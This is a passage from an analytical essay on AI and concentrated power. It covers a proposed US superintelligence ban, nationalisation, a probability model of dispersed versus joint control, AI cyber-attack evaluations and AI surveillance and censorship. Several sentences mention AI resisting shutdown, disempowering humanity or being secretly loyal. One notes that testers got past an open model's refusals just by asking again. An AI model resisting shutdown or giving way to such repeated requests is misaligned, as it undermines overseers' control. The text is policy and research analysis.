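The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would restrain the companies without having the government buy them, by permanently forbidding anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it on 23 September 2026.

Sanders and Casar's definition of artificial superintelligence changed during September. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. That might have covered models already on sale. Their later announcement, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains.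 Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had established safety rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that developers would then need federal approval to deploy an advanced system. The department would monitor models at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

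Casar says he fears both rogue AI and superintelligence in the hands of "the wrong humans". A ban that applied to everyone would address the second danger better than nationalisation, because no president would inherit the strongest systems. But the sponsors' summaries describe penalties for people and companies, and do not mention the army or the intelligence services. The department would decide what AI anyone could deploy below the level of the ban. Presidents can dismiss the heads of cabinet departments, and the scientists on the department's board would only give advice.

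David Sacks, the former AI czar, expects such a department to demand that developers suppress "disinformation" before it approves their models. He thinks this would lead to a surveillance and censorship state, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). The sponsors' summaries give the department no role in policing political content, but officials who can withhold approval on safety grounds can also pressure a company about other things. The same is true of Republican officials, and Sacks defended the June order against Anthropic.

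Other proposals divide the power differently. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan in November, wants an independent agency that could inspect laboratories, block releases and order a shutdown. Senators from both parties have been negotiating a federal power to block unsafe models, which companies could challenge in court, an outside check that the Sanders–Casar summaries do not mention. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would let a single official, the secretary of homeland security, order a company to shut down its AI products.

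The Sanders–Casar bill has the support of some employees at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but it had little chance in the Republican Congress. Democrats won control in the November midterms and take over in January. In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Representative Yassamin Ansari calls a pause and a ban on superintelligence the top priority for Congress. President Trump, who has resisted much milder rules, could still veto either measure.

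### The fusion of state and company power

Some critics think states and companies are becoming partners rather than rivals, so neither will restrain the other. Sharma and Monalisa describe a "growing fusion of public authority and private technological power". Their example is Palantir, which sells software for defence, intelligence, immigration and policing. A government that uses a company's software to identify and classify people remains sovereign in law, but depends on that company to exercise that power.

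Governments and AI companies also have financial ties. In 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Trump administration has acquired shares in more than two dozen companies in various industries, including 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, support public shareholding but complain that the public had little or no say in these deals. A government may lose money by restraining a company it partly owns, and a company that depends on government contracts may lose them by refusing an order. Madison's system relies on rival powers to restrain each other, and it doesn't work if they profit from the same abuses.

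Competition with China gives the government and technology companies a reason to cooperate. The AI Now Institute argues that people who see AI as an arms race come to view any restraint on companies as unpatriotic. Savage Minds' *Big Tech and Democracy* adds that the government can use contracts and subsidies as leverage over the companies. According to *Oligarchical AI Neocolonialism*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, President Trump personally intervened with Nvidia's board in November 2026 to get its chief executive reinstated. If that account is right, the president now has a say in who runs the leading maker of AI chips.

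Companies may want closer ties with the state. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, claims that OpenAI and Anthropic have started calling for government involvement to escape copyright lawsuits and secure their finances. He is not neutral, since Palantir relies on government business and he advocates a partnership between the state and the software industry.

All governments buy from companies, and a contract alone does not stop either side from ending the relationship. A government and its supplier can fairly be called fused when neither could function without the other. A company that spends tens of billions of dollars does not depend on a $200 million contract to that degree. The Commerce Department was willing to act against Anthropic, and Anthropic has contested the Pentagon's claim to decide how soldiers may use its models. The two sides therefore still restrain each other at times,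 but mostly through executive orders and private contracts, which give legislators and the public little say.

### Who would run a public AI company?

Nationalisation would move control of AI from unelected company leaders to an executive branch that many supporters of public ownership distrust. Several readers of Schneier and Sanders's essay raised this objection, and one predicted that the current administration would use the laboratories for authoritarian control. A reader of Cotra's essay thought that nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state, and that the executive branch would then decide which goals the models were trained to pursue. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026), which supports public ownership, also warns that nationalisation alone would worsen AI's harms under the current administration.

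Citizens have no vote on who runs a privately owned AI company, but they can elect legislators who tax it, regulate it or break it up. Public ownership would also let voters indirectly dismiss the management every few years, but only while elections remained fair. So it would offer little protection against a government that used AI to avoid losing elections.

Supporters of public ownership can reply that private ownership has not kept the executive branch out of the companies' affairs. Depending on its safeguards, a law that nationalized the companies and specified who could give them orders might restrain a president more than the present informal arrangements do.

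Senator Sanders's plan provides few safeguards against government misuse, because the government itself would vote the public's shares. If it held half the shares in each of several competing companies, it could also make them act together, and citizens would lose the protection that rival developers provide. Non-voting shares would avoid this problem, but they would give the public money without any control.

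Schneier and Sanders's plan is better, since a president can't easily dismiss the board of a city-owned utility. But models are easy to copy, so a president who controlled the national laboratories could have the army run the laboratories' models on its own computers, without the utilities. Congress could investigate and cut the laboratories' budget, though it usually acts more slowly than a president and may not want to act when the president's party controls it.

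Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* offers a more encouraging precedent. In 1921 Henry Ford tried to acquire government factories and lease a dam on the Tennessee River. Congress refused, and a public body, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), later took charge of the region's hydroelectric power. The TVA shows that public ownership of an important technology can work, but a dam, unlike AI, is of little use for surveillance.

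*Jacobin* argues that the people whose lives AI changes most, such as workers whose jobs are at risk, should have a real say in how companies develop and use it, and that control should not be left to elected officials. It also cites Cecilia Rikap, who favours international democratic control because the data behind AI models came from all over the world. Either arrangement would address the worry about a president more directly than a change of owner would, if the new bodies had the legal power to refuse his orders.

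Ackerman admits that he has no full programme, but he suggests that politicians should appoint only judges who would permit legal action against the AI companies' owners. Those judges might help a government to take over the companies, but citizens would then have to rely on the same judges to restrain that government.

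## When does dispersal lower the risk?

Both a company and a government that takes it over can abuse powerful AI, so changing the owner doesn't settle whether people are safer with one holder or several. Supporters of dispersal expect rival holders to stop an abuser, while supporters of concentration see each extra holder as another possible abuser. Both can be right, and which effect is larger depends mostly on how often attempted abuse succeeds when other people can resist it.

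### A model with invented numbers

A simple model with invented probabilities for a fixed period, such as a decade, can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose that a single holder, whom nobody can check, has a 5 per cent chance of abusing its power. Suppose instead that *n* separate holders have the same AI, that each attempts an abuse with probability *q*, and that an attempt succeeds with probability *s*. The chance of at least one successful abuse is then 1 − (1 − *qs*)ⁿ. If *s* stays fixed as holders are added, this chance rises, which is the argument that more holders mean more danger, but the case for dispersal is that rivals reduce *s*.

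| Holders | Chance that each attempts an abuse | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Risk of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 50% | 22% |
| 10 | 5% | 10% | 4.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% |

The ten holders might be a few governments and companies. They are more than four times as dangerous as one holder if half of all attempts at abuse succeed, and very slightly safer if a tenth succeed. The ten thousand might be people running a powerful open-weight model on their own machines. Only one in a thousand of them would attempt an abuse, but if attempts succeed half the time, at least one almost certainly will.

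When each holder is as likely to attempt an abuse as the sole holder would have been, dispersal lowers the risk only if fewer than roughly one in n attempts succeed, where n is the number of holders. Three holders have to defeat two attempts in three, ten have to defeat nine in ten, and a hundred have to defeat 99 in a hundred. Each of the ten thousand holders in the table is much less likely to attempt an abuse, but they still have to defeat about 99.5 per cent of attempts.

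Rivals can also change how often anybody tries. A holder who expects to fail may not try, and if this lowered *q* from 5 to 2 per cent, ten holders would be as safe as one even if 26 per cent of their attempts succeeded. But a holder who fears that somebody else will strike first has a new reason to try.

### Several keys

Under joint authority, an abuse needs the agreement of every keyholder. If each of three keyholders has an independent 5 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that all three are corrupt is 0.05³, or 0.0125 per cent. This is 400 times lower than the 5 per cent risk with a single keyholder.

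However, independence is hard to guarantee. One party might appoint all three keyholders or supply the software that advises them. If there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody captures all three, the risk rises to about 1 per cent, nearly all of it from capture. Adding a fourth key would barely help, because anyone who could capture three keyholders might well capture four.

Keyholders can also block actions that are needed. If each of the three wrongly refuses 10 per cent of the time, the system fails in 27 per cent of emergencies. Requiring only two keys out of three would cut this to 2.8 per cent. The risk of abuse would rise from about 1 to 1.7 per cent, on the optimistic assumption that two keys are no easier to capture than three. A country that feared a sudden attack might reasonably accept that higher risk.

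All these figures apply only if the keys really control the AI. A general with an unlocked copy of the model doesn't need anyone's key.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, every abuse is equally bad. But a dictator with a monopoly on AI might rule for ever, whereas if he were one of ten holders, the others could help to remove him. Abuses would be more frequent with ten holders, but if each did a tenth as much harm as an abuse by a sole holder, the ten would do half as much harm on average, even with a 50 per cent success rate. This reasoning doesn't apply to an engineered plague, which could kill just as many people however many others held the technology.

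It also assumes that the holders are independent, but Sienicki and Sienicki point out that shared models or infrastructure can make their failures correlated. For example, ten holders would be no safer than a single holder if all ten had built on the same secretly loyal model.

The calculation also leaves out war between the holders. Three holders form three pairs, but ten form 45. If each pair had a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophic war, the total risk would be about 0.3 per cent with three holders and 4.4 per cent with ten. With ten holders, the risk from war alone would nearly equal the 5 per cent risk that dispersal was supposed to reduce.

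Finally, a single success rate leaves out who is resisting whom. Foreign rivals do little to stop domestic repression, so its success rate depends mainly on resistance from courts, regional governments and companies inside the country.

### Harm without malice

A holder with good intentions can also cause a disaster. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which everyone wants only the common good and anyone can take some step alone. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne strain of the virus. Most think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. The unilateralist's curse is that the more people are able to act, the more likely it is that at least one will overestimate the benefits and go ahead.

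In their model, each agent's estimate of an action's value equals the true value plus a random error. Suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed, and the action's true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero. Each agent then has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging the action worthwhile. The chance that at least one agent makes this mistake is about 50 per cent with four agents and 82 per cent with ten. If ten developers must each decide whether a powerful model is safe to publish, the most optimistic developer effectively decides for everyone.

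Joint authority has the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic member can block a worthwhile action. Bostrom and colleagues cite the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. The same mathematics applies. If three keyholders each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, they will block a worthwhile action about 27 per cent of the time.

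Their remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which people in such a situation become less willing to act, or to block others, on their own judgement. The group could pool its information, hold a majority vote, or demand stronger evidence as it grows. A majority vote works well in the model because outliers at either end have little effect on the result.

In an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) raise a serious objection to their own principle. The historical record may favour people who defied the consensus, such as Galileo. An online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, emphasises this concession. But people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and past societies may have been so conformist that some defiance was a useful correction.

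The other objection matters more for state misuse. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most officials with access to them presumably thought he should not. If he had deferred to an imagined vote of his colleagues, the public would not have learned what the papers contained. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the vote might include outsiders. Officials who benefit from an AI surveillance programme are therefore the wrong people to decide whether anyone may expose it. A group decision makes more sense when somebody wants to publish a model that could help start a pandemic, provided the group includes people other than the developers who would profit from the release.

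### How often attacks succeed

Coups and engineered plagues are too rare to give a reliable success rate, but hacking is common and better recorded. It is also directly relevant to state misuse, because a government could hack its opponents and a conspirator could hack an army. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations with weak security, describes the offence–defence balance as a comparison of how much each side must invest to win.

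AI has become much better at attacking computer networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built an imitation company network called Zero Energy with no planned route in. An AI system starts with a connection to the network but no password, and has to gain administrative control of the research systems. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

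A real attacker might be much less successful. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. One important Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router's configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Breaking into a network is only one step in a coup or a catastrophe, so a 100 per cent success rate in this test does not mean that *s* is 100 per cent.

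Defenders can use the same abilities. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which one AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws planted by the organisers in 54 million lines of code and repaired 61 per cent. The update notes that an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. But an attack usually takes several steps, and a defender may detect any of them.

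Contests in which AI systems attack and defend at the same time allow a more direct comparison of attack and defense. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports no significant difference between how often attackers gained entry and how often defenders protected their systems while keeping their services running. This is evidence that attackers do not inevitably have the advantage. However, a hospital is harder to protect than a competition server, and the models were much weaker than those of late 2026.

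### What happened when defenders went first

The best real-world evidence comes from Project Glasswing. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was far better at finding software flaws than any publicly available model. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared 13 of these firms, including Anthropic, with Chinese technology firms, which could not use the model. Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, with the largest increase for the most damaging kinds. Vendors also fixed reported flaws about as quickly as before.

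The effect on attacks is less clear. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. This share then fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms, a fall Mosk calls "suggestive". But Mosk found no change in the number of exploited flaws relative to other large companies outside China. The share fell mainly because the Glasswing firms disclosed many additional flaws that attackers were not using. Because exploitation is so rare, the data can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction.

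Defenders with a better model found and fixed far more weaknesses, and no wave of attacks followed. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that attacks became less successful. It is also weak evidence of what happens when attackers have equally good models, because the attackers here had no access to Mythos. Defenders may also have found flaws faster than they fixed them. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, whereas Mosk estimates about 470 additional disclosures a month.

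Publishing a repair can help attackers, because it shows them where the weakness was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, analysed security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Faster discovery therefore helps defenders most when repairs reach users quickly, but many users are slow to install them.

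Glasswing's protection was uneven too. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and cyber security, argues that a country cut off from frontier models can face stronger attackers without equivalent defences. The same is true of a hospital with old software and no security staff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that critical services struggle to adopt AI defences because there are no standard ways to check that the tools are reliable, while attackers don't need such checks. Concentrated access might therefore lower *s* for attacks on Microsoft but raise it for attacks on a foreign ministry or a small newspaper.

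### The open-weight lag

The delay between the best closed models and comparable open ones determines how long defenders have before many more people gain the same capability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that the leading open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. In 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026, but used a different measure, so it's unclear whether the gap is still shrinking. For general ability, Epoch AI has found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

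If open models took four to seven months to match Mythos Preview, the Glasswing firms would have had until some time between August and November 2026. But AISI warns that its measurements don't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos made. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had not done so in July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), placed it well below the newest frontier models in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder reports that it scored 32.2 per cent on a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading American models. It also completed a full simulated attack in one of ten attempts.

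K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. AISI got past the occasional refusals of another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, just by asking again. A long simulated attack cost an estimated $1.19 with that model, compared with about $85 with the closed models. Once the weights are public, the main limit on the number of potential attackers is therefore how many people want to try.

Open models help defenders as well. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, who opposes the release of dangerous capabilities, replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics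 in a week but a hospital can't. Both could be right, since Hugging Face has engineers who can start using a new model at once.

This evidence favours giving defenders access before everyone else, but not keeping such models closed forever. A lag of a few months helps only if defenders repair their systems during it, and people outside the favoured companies need access to the repairs. Government officials who choose which defenders get early access could favour their allies.

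### What would change the estimate

The estimate of *s* should rise sharply if an open-weight model takes over a network like Zero Energy while a competent security team is trying to stop it. It should also rise if attackers exploit more flaws after obtaining models as good as Mythos, or if the open-weight lag becomes shorter than the time ordinary organisations need to install patches. It should fall if fewer attacks use previously unknown flaws in the Glasswing firms' products, since that would show that AI is finding flaws before attackers do. Mosk expects any such drop to be delayed, because most of the attacks seen in the first six months after the launch had probably been developed before it.

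None of these findings would settle the question for biology. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, but protecting people against a new virus takes far longer. Making a virus also takes laboratory skills that an attacker can't download. The most useful evidence would be a controlled trial in which beginners attempted the relevant laboratory work, some with the newest AI models and some with only the internet. If the AI group did much better, the case for restricting those models would be stronger, even if defenders turned out to have the advantage in hacking. If the two groups did about equally well, restricting the models would do less to prevent an attack, though the trial could not show how much AI helps experts.

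Almost all the risk in joint authority comes from the invented 1 per cent chance of capture, so that number most needs evidence. Researchers could start by counting how often ruling parties have taken control of courts, regulators and auditors that were supposed to be independent. If this happens in one country in ten over a decade, a three-key system would be about twice as dangerous as the unchecked holder in the model.

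## Do AI tools help governments hold power? The evidence so far

The best measurements come from China, where police forces bought facial recognition on a large scale in the 2010s. These measurements suggest that the technology reduces protest. Evidence from other countries mostly shows what governments bought or did, not whether it helped them stay in office.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

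In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined records of unrest in China with records of police purchases. The unrest data came from GDELT, a project that automatically extracts events from news reports, and covered 9,267 protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. For the purchases, they searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies. In one 2018 contract, a police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

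When unrest in a prefecture, the administrative level below a province, rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of this technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

It was harder to find out whether these purchases reduced later unrest. Police buy the most AI where they expect trouble, so the places with the most AI might also have the most protests, even if the AI reduces them. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but which police can't control. They gave an algorithm 18 weather measurements and data on whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China, and it selected the combinations that best predicted local unrest. They then compared how much protest-friendly weather increased unrest in prefectures with different amounts of police AI.

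An increase of one standard deviation in police AI cut the effect of favourable weather by about a quarter. A similar increase in AI and cameras combined cut it by more than half, but cameras alone made no detectable difference.

Although the weather is effectively random, the AI purchases are not, so a police force that buys AI may also be doing other things to prevent protest, such as recruiting informers. Beraja and colleagues found no significant effect from AI bought by bodies such as schools and hospitals, which suggests that the result doesn't just reflect modern or competent local government. However, the margins of error for police and non-police AI overlap. The basic estimate for police AI is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, though it reaches the usual 5 per cent level when the calculation accounts for population. No independent replication seems to have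 appeared. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that police AI reduces protest, but weak evidence of how much.

Even if the estimate is right, the effect is modest. If favourable weather would otherwise have led to eight extra protests, a one-quarter reduction would still leave six. Beraja and colleagues say they do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI.

The police contracts also helped the companies. Firms that won their first police contract after a period of high local unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 48.6 per cent. Some of these were for commercial customers, and the firms became three times as likely to start exporting. Other AI firms did not seem to suffer. Government spending on repression can therefore fund better AI, which then makes repression easier. China developed this industry while trading with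 the rest of the world, so it avoided the isolation that Caplan argued makes tyrannies fall behind technologically.

### Selling surveillance abroad

For *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), Beraja, Kao and colleagues compiled 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. China's surveillance AI exports went disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies, compared with its exports of other advanced technologies. American surveillance AI exports showed no such pattern.

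Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years when they had more unrest. Their purchases had not been rising beforehand, which suggests they were reacting to the unrest. Mature democracies did not react this way.

The countries that bought more Chinese AI during unrest also saw the quality of their elections decline. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that the AI caused the decline, since a ruler who wants more control might buy cameras, import weapons and harass the opposition. Elections also deteriorated in autocracies and weak democracies that bought American AI during unrest, although that estimate is less certain. The buyer's intentions may therefore matter more than which country sold the AI.

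### Finding known opponents and unknown ones

Russian police have used facial recognition against individual protesters for years. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Broad Facial Recognition Use Undermines Rights* (2021) cites media reports of more than a dozen detentions and prosecutions based on it after demonstrations in January 2021 over the arrest of opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Police stopped some people before a protest because they were on a list of repeat participants. Worldcrunch's *Russia's Boom In Facial Recognition Cameras To Crack Down On Dissent* reports that the number of Russian regions using the technology rose from five to 62 in two years.

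In *How Russian State Uses Cameras Against Protesters*, the Russian human rights group OVD-Info used court rulings and detainees' testimony to show that the authorities conceal the use of facial recognition in protest cases. The published total of such cases is therefore probably too low.

Police in these cases were looking for people whose faces they already had on file. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) accepts that AI does this well, but argues that it is much worse at finding unknown dissidents in a large population. Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats to the regime, and classifies 99 per cent of people correctly. It will probably catch almost all of the ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The police will waste effort and make enemies if they pursue everyone flagged, but they will miss more of the real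 threats if they raise the threshold for suspicion.

Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate the point when they say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. A system that was right 99.99 per cent of the time would flag only about 100 innocent people. Even the less accurate system would cut the number of people to investigate from a million to 10,000, and a brutal regime might be content to harass them all.

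A dictatorship may never have the data to make its AI tools highly accurate. People change their slang, leave their phones at home or wear masks when they know that software is monitoring them. Local officials hide incidents when their superiors want stability and exaggerate them when their superiors want vigilance. A more powerful model trained on these records would still learn from false information.

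China's Covid controls show how such a system can also provoke the public. A colour-coded app determined whether people could travel or enter public places. In 2022, officials in Henan Province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. That November, anger at the lockdowns led to demonstrations in several cities, and in December the government abandoned most of its restrictions. It then detained or pressured some of the protesters. Surveillance did not prevent protests big enough to help change national policy, but the Communist Party stayed in power.

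### Purchased data and immigration enforcement

Governments can also use data that private companies have collected. Data brokers sell records of where people's phones have been, and software can combine these with addresses, number plates and social media posts to work out a person's movements and contacts. In 2023 the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security found that three of the department's agencies, including Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), had bought phone-location data without following its privacy policies.

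Local cameras can serve national agencies too. Flock Safety, a private American company, provides number-plate readers to neighbourhoods and businesses. *From Democracies to Autocracies* cites a report on emails that revealed informal cooperation on surveillance between ICE and local police. Such cooperation could give a federal agency access to information it had no mandate to collect itself.

The clearest American example of automated targeting of critics also concerns immigration. In March 2025, officials told the news site Axios that the State Department would use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts and cancel the visas of any who appeared to support Hamas. A search like this could easily flag lawful criticism of the war in Gaza as support for terrorism. It might also frighten students who were not flagged, but nobody seems to have measured whether it reduced protest.

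Congress may provide better information. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the incoming Democratic majority has signalled it will investigate federal agencies' use of AI surveillance tools. Investigators could ask how many people each system flagged, how many of them had broken the law, and what happened to those who had not.

Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* describes a study of six AI systems, including Flock's cameras and the facial-recognition vans used by 13 British police forces. The researchers chose systems with enough reliable information to study, so their work can explain how these tools operate but not how often they keep a government in office. British police were already using live facial recognition when the governing party lost the 2024 election. Courts, a free press and fair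 elections can keep such tools from making a government harder to remove.

### Language models as censors

Chinese rules introduced in August 2023 require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values" and forbid anything that threatens national unity or the government's authority. In practice, developers must keep politically sensitive material out of the training data and block forbidden answers, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*.

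The techniques for doing this come largely from AI safety. Alignment means making a model behave as its developers intend, and companies use it to stop models from, for example, explaining how to build a bomb. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, point out that the same methods work on any subject. A censor can intervene at three stages:

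- Before training, developers can remove unwanted material from the data. This is expensive, but a model can't repeat facts that it never learned unless somebody supplies them later.
- After the initial training, developers can teach the model which questions to refuse. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 such prompts, about half of them about political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.
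- While the model is running, hidden instructions or a separate filter can change its answers. This is cheap and easy to adjust. Journalists saw one Chinese model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* cites tests showing that DeepSeek's R1-0528 was the company's most heavily censored version up to that time. The model often answered sensitive questions with standard government phrases. Chinese censorship also affects Western models, which sometimes avoid sensitive subjects when prompted in Simplified Chinese because so much of the available Chinese text has been censored.

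Private owners can use the same techniques. Ball and Hackemann describe how Elon Musk changed his company's model, Grok, to reflect his views. After one set of changes, which included an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", Grok praised Hitler. So it can be easy to change a model's politics but hard to control exactly how they change.

Ball and Hackemann consider the libertarian objection that alignment research should stop because adults should decide for themselves what to read. On this view, jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions, are useful in the same way as software that gets around internet censorship. Ball and Hackemann reply that without alignment, criminals and terrorists could use AI more easily and vulnerable users could come to harm. They would rather have outside audits, standard tests for censorship and competition between models.

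China bans Western models and censors its own, so its citizens can still use AI for work without reading much criticism of the party. Alignment lets the government keep the economic benefits that a complete ban would sacrifice, which weakens the objection that the danger is exaggerated because governments can simply ban models they dislike. A stronger objection is that courts in democracies protect free speech, but Ball and Hackemann note that this depends on a state being willing and able to enforce its laws. In the United States, the constitutional right to free speech might even protect a company that manipulated its own model.

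AI also helps governments censor what people post. Systems described by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) scan text, photos and videos in real time and can block a post before it spreads. One weakness is that people who fear punishment censor themselves, which leaves fewer examples of open dissent to train the systems on. A paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) tested this with data on Chinese censorship and found that AI censors were less accurate where there had been more repression. This probably matters more for detecting new kinds of dissent than for suppressing familiar ones. For example, a chatbot can refuse questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre without being able to recognise coded criticism.

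This evidence concerns what models block or refuse to discuss. It doesn't show how much censored chatbots change people's beliefs, or whether people who use them are less likely to protest.

### Soldiers and crowds

Research on uprisings supports the idea that rulers depend on other people's obedience. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 for their book *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). About 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. Campaigns were more likely to succeed when soldiers and police defected, and large nonviolent movements were better at causing defections. However, defection is partly a result of a ruler's weakness, because soldiers are also quicker to abandon a ruler who already seems likely to fall.

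AI could help a ruler by keeping protests small or by replacing the people who might refuse to shoot at protesters. *AI-tocracy* provides some evidence that AI keeps protests small. It also contains a hint of replacement, since police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying AI, and a larger share of the new recruits did desk jobs. But the study does not show that AI replaced anyone whose job was to use force, and desk officers can still leak information or ignore an alert.

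Iran's recent history suggests that governments still need people to use force. After the protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI-equipped cameras to catch women who broke the Islamic dress code, but many women continued to defy it. In January 2026, millions of people demonstrated across all 31 provinces. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people. Governments have long used foreign fighters when their own soldiers might sympathise with the crowd. The cameras may have helped the police find protesters afterwards, but they did not stop people from protesting, and the regime still needed men who were willing to kill them.

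Protest movements have become less successful, but that does not by itself show that surveillance is working. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that only about a third of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010. She attributed much of the decline to the movements themselves, which had become smaller and relied too heavily on street demonstrations. To attribute the decline to AI, researchers would need to show that success fell most where governments had bought it.

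### What would show that a regime had become permanent

No study has shown that AI makes a regime permanent. The closest evidence is a comparison of 44 autocracies and weak democracies in the export study. One of the 21 countries that imported more Chinese surveillance AI than the median during periods of high unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. If imports made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. The rulers most determined to stay in power may also have bought the most AI, and might have kept power without it.

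There are only a few dozen such countries, so researchers will need more years of data and better comparisons. They could study what happens when a leader dies, a war goes badly or the economy collapses, since these events often bring regimes down. If governments that use a lot of AI survived such crises much more often than otherwise similar governments, that would be evidence that AI helps them hold power.

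The comparison would be more convincing if some governments had lacked AI for reasons unrelated to their own plans. Company policies might provide such cases, since IBM, Microsoft and Google have each restricted sales of surveillance AI to some or all government customers. Researchers could compare countries that relied on these suppliers with countries that did not, provided the first group couldn't switch to a Chinese supplier.

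Even if a regime survived for several decades, that would not prove it was permanent, as the Soviet Union lasted almost 70 years before it collapsed. Researchers could get an earlier warning by recording how many soldiers and police a regime needs, how much it pays to keep them loyal, and how often they refuse orders. The most worrying result would be a government that survived by using machines to put down a mass uprising after much of its army had refused to fight.

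## Can a company refuse its government? The Anthropic case

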